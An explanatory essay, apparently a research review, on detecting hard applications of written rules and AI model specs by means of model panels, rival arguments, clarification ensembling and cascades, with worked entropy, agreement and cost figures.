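Some of the disagreement probably also comes from rules that have little to do with the conversation. A reply containing a soup recipe neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, and models may differ on whether silence complies. (DELTA scores have a similar problem with rules that don't address a case.)

He and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a rule reduces disagreement. They gave one model 12 prompts, each describing a way to interpret rules, such as narrowly or broadly. In one version, the program gave a smaller model three conversations on which the 12 prompts led to different verdicts, and the smaller model proposed ten new wordings of the rule. The program kept the wording with the lowest entropy and repeated the process until the improvement became very small. Another version trained the smaller model to find wordings that produced agreement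 without changing much of the text.

The best revisions greatly reduced the average entropy on 5,000 other conversations. Changing the rule about overall threats to humanity to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered its entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. Changing a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty into a rule not to "promote or condone" them lowered its entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. The soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version, but the recipe doesn't obviously oppose torture. The interpreters may therefore have agreed more because the new rule requires less, although most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. Since all 12 interpreters were the same model, the experiment doesn't show that different models, or people, would agree about the new rules.

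A panel of models detects disagreement without anyone writing down a reading of the rule. Each model applies its own reading and returns only a verdict. If six verdicts allow a skateboard and four ban it, the office learns that the verdicts are split, but not whether the split is over the word "vehicle" or the purpose of the ban. The panel also weights each reading by how many models use it, not by how well a person could defend it, so a good reading that no model uses has no effect on the score.

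The permitted answers also affect the score. A panel that must answer yes or no can't report indecision, but if a third answer is allowed, models may differ in how often they choose it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing pairs of values. These made up between 48% and 100% of a model's answers, depending on the model. The comparisons were about values in general, not written rules, but they suggest that the score from a panel with a "depends" option could vary greatly with the models in it.

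### Comparing what models do

Another way to look for problems in a set of rules is to compare how models behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement.

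They then checked responses from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Three models, one of which had also written some of the responses, judged compliance by majority vote. All five responses failed in 9.7% of the scenarios on which the OpenAI models diverged most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they diverged least. Scenarios with high disagreement had a failure rate of 5.1%, compared with 1.1% for randomly chosen ones.

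Zhang and colleagues focus on cases where all five responses fail. They reason that if the rules are clear, five very different responses should include an acceptable one. If none is acceptable, the rules may contradict each other, and they found examples of this. But they also counted a response as failing if the judges called it ambiguous, and they designed every scenario to create a conflict, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday requests.

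Behaviour can also differ when the verdicts are the same. In the sample with the 5.1% failure rate, all five responses passed in 17.9% of scenarios. Similarly, two park officials may agree that the rule bans a skateboard, but one gives a warning and the other a fine.

The three judges provide more direct evidence of hard applications, because they all judged the same responses under the same rules. Each pair agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.42:

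κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement was 70%, and the implied chance agreement is about 48%. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the Model Spec. Dong and colleagues cite a similar result from 2026, in which different interpreters of one AI constitution agreed 73% of the time.

### When every model chooses the same reading

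A panel of models can agree on a case that divides people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models the official grading regulation and a model answer, and had them grade the same 15 exam answers. The examiners and the models gave similar grades on ten answers, for which the regulation was clear enough.

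The other five were answers to a single question. The regulation does not specify how to grade a correct conclusion that omits a decisive section of the law. Two examiners treated the omission as minor and gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near the first two examiners' range, three gave grades between the two positions, and one came close to the strict examiner's grades but did not match them consistently. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to grade strictly.

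The study is very small, and only one person held the minority position. But it shows how a panel could miss a hard application even with 26 members from many companies. If each model independently had a 30% chance of adopting the minority reading, a panel of ten would produce at least one dissent about 97% of the time, but it may produce none if all ten have learned to prefer the same reading.

How people choose models for a panel can make this worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers often select a model judge because it agrees with the average human grade. This excludes any model that shares the minority's view, so high agreement among the remaining models is partly a result of the selection.

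He and colleagues also found a shared preference. They looked at conversations where telling a model to read a rule narrowly or broadly led to opposite verdicts, then checked which verdict each model gave without instructions. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading. For two rules, including one about existential risks, the broad reading dominated entirely. A panel could therefore agree on such a case even though each member would reverse its verdict if told to read the rule narrowly.

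Giving some members of the panel that instruction is an easy way to look for the missing dissent, but somebody has to decide which instructions are reasonable. Adding more simulated people is less promising. Dong and colleagues note that when researchers prompt a model repeatedly for new raters or cases, the results increasingly resemble earlier ones. A score can therefore become stable as the panel grows, even if the panel doesn't represent a wider range of views.

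### Looking for one good rival

One defensible argument for the opposite verdict is enough to show that an application is hard. An office can look for one without listing every reading:

1. Ask a model for a verdict.
2. Ask for the strongest case for the opposite verdict, using the same rule and facts.
3. Have a separate judge decide whether a competent person could defend that case.
4. Flag the application if the answer is yes.

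This could flag the memorial truck as a hard case. A model might first classify the truck as banned, then, when prompted for the other side, generate the argument that the rule is meant to stop traffic and a truck on a pedestal isn't traffic.

Asking for the best opposing case could also help a judge who consults a model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss Judge Newsom, who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean changing the shape of land to make it attractive, or just maintaining what grows there. They argue that a single answer sidelines the alternatives the parties are arguing about. The opposing case would include at least one of those alternatives.

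A good rival shows that the application is hard, but a bad one doesn't show that it is easy, because the model may have overlooked a better argument.

The main difficulty is that a model can generate an argument for almost any verdict. If asked why a family car should be allowed into the park, it could answer that the ban protects quiet and that this car is electric. Multiple-choice tests suggest that models do not reliably report when there is no good argument. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of legal citations, cites earlier findings that models keep choosing an option even when every option is wrong, and that they lose much of their accuracy when "none of the above" is correct. This evidence is indirect, because choosing an option is a different task from arguing for a verdict.

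The method therefore depends mostly on the judge in step 3. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications are hard, and that the judge accepts the rival argument in 80 of them. If the judge also accepts 10% of the arguments in settled applications, the method flags 90 of those and its precision is 47%. If the judge accepts 30%, the method flags 270 and its precision falls to 23%. Recall is 80% in both cases.

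The judge should probably be someone who hasn't yet given a verdict, because people who have made up their minds may not benefit much from considering the other side. For example, the American attorneys who had to think of reasons why their own cases might fail stayed as overconfident as the other attorneys.

### Listing the readings

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, developed a method that states the interpretations explicitly:

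1. Have a model write several clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that the country is the US.
2. Add each clarification to the question and sample ten answers.
3. Group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy for each clarified question.
4. Pool the answers to all the clarified questions, compute the entropy of the pool, and subtract the average entropy from step 3.

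If *p*ₖ is the distribution of answers under clarification *k*, and there are *K* clarifications with equal weight, the ambiguity score is

*A* = H((1/*K*) Σ *p*ₖ) − (1/*K*) Σ H(*p*ₖ).

Inoshita and Ueno applied this subtraction to several networks. Here the model stays the same and only the clarifications differ, so the result measures how much the answer depends on the interpretation.

Subtracting the average entropy from the pooled entropy gives an ambiguity score, which separates two kinds of doubt that a single entropy score combines. Suppose one reading of "vehicle" is anything with a motor and another is anything that carries a person. A model assigns a 5% chance that a skateboard is banned under the motor reading and a 95% chance under the other. The pooled entropy is 1 bit and the average entropy is 0.29, so the ambiguity score is 0.71. If the model can't identify a perambulator,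 it might assign a 40% chance of a ban under both readings. The pooled and average entropies are then both 0.97, and the ambiguity score is 0.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, using GPT-3.5 for the answers. It identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy and asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous each had an AUROC of 0.55. With the clarifications people had written for the dataset, the method's AUROC was 0.90, so most of its remaining error seems to come from bad or missing clarifications. The models are old, and questions about facts are easier to clarify than rules because the dataset supplies a correct answer for each interpretation.

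Later models are better at listing interpretations, but their lists are still often wrong. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model with information about only the later film can't detect this ambiguity from the question alone. Even the strongest model tested could give noticeably fewer answers, on average, than the questions allowed.

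A model can give a bad list even when it knows the right answers. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 once for all the plausible answers to each of 100 carefully checked questions. It produced exactly the right set for 35% of them, compared with 15% for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The right set included only answers that the model could give after someone else clarified the question. Some of the wrong lists may have contained extra answers, but others presumably left out answers that the model knew.

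Their own method asks the model several times for a list of answers, has it write a clarification for each one, and then asks the clarified question again. It removes any answer the model doesn't reliably return to. This removed many false entries, but it can't add a missing one. If all the readings on a list lead to a ban, the ambiguity score is 0, whether the application is settled or the list omits the reading that would permit the skateboard.

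Tang and colleagues treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. The park rule has only two possible verdicts, so a list needs just one reading that bans the skateboard and one that allows it. Listing readings to detect hardness is then much like looking for one good rival reading. It also has the same weakness, because a consistent reading isn't always a defensible one. For example, a model could define a vehicle as anything that moves and ban a dog every time.

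A fuller list of interpretations can still be useful once someone has flagged the application. A reviewer who learns that people disagree about whether a vehicle needs a motor can start with that question. The reviewer couldn't learn this from a panel's 6–4 split alone.

### The cost for 100,000 cases

The number of model calls depends on how the office sets up each method. The figures below assume one call per verdict or sampled answer.

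| Method | Calls per case | Calls for 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 100,000 |
| One rival and a judge | 3 | 300,000 |
| Panel of ten | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Five readings, ten answers each | 51 | 5,100,000 |

The extra call in the last row is for listing the readings. An office could make one list per rule and reuse it, which would save almost 100,000 calls but miss readings that become apparent only in unusual cases. Using token probabilities could save much more, because one call that gives the model's probability of a ban can replace ten samples. The last method would then need only about 600,000 calls. Calls also vary in price, because an argument for the opposite verdict is much longer than a yes or no.

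### Cascades

A *cascade* saves calls by checking every case with a signal that requires few calls and reserving a method that requires more for the flagged cases. Chen and colleagues recommend this order for ambiguous questions, detecting the ambiguity before clarifying it, partly because writing a clarification can remove the ambiguity before anyone has measured it.

As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 cases are hard. A strict flag marks 15,000 cases, including 6,000 hard ones, and a loose flag marks 40,000, including 8,500 hard ones. A panel of ten recognises 90% of the hard cases it sees and wrongly marks 5% of the settled ones. The cheap signal takes one call per case.

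| Method | Calls | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict flag alone | 100,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Strict flag, then panel | 250,000 | 54% | 92% |
| Loose flag, then panel | 500,000 | 77% | 83% |
| Panel for every case | 1,000,000 | 90% | 67% |

Adding the panel to the strict flag greatly improves precision but slightly lowers recall. The panel never sees the 4,000 hard applications that the flag left out, so it can only remove cases from the flagged set. If the flag has recall *R*, and the panel recognises a share *s* of the hard applications that reach it, the recall of the cascade is

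*R* × *s* ≤ *R*.

Even a perfect panel would leave recall at 60%. If the flag treats the memorial truck as an ordinary truck, a larger or better panel won't help.

An office can easily miss this if it tests the panel only on flagged cases, where it would measure 90% recall. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the general point that when one decision maker passes a case to another, the output of the whole system is what matters. To measure that output, the office also has to send the panel a random sample of unflagged cases.

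Whether a cascade is worthwhile depends on how much money or time each verdict takes. Running the panel on every case, rather than only those caught by the loose flag, finds 1,350 more hard applications but takes 500,000 more calls, or about 370 for each one found. If a call costs a tenth of a cent, preventing a miss that might cause 100 minutes of work costs about 37 cents. An office with short cases and cheap models would then have little reason to restrict the panel to flagged cases, even after allowing five minutes to review each additional flag. But if the panel is made up of people who need two minutes per verdict, finding one more hard application takes over 12 hours, and the office would do better to accept the miss.
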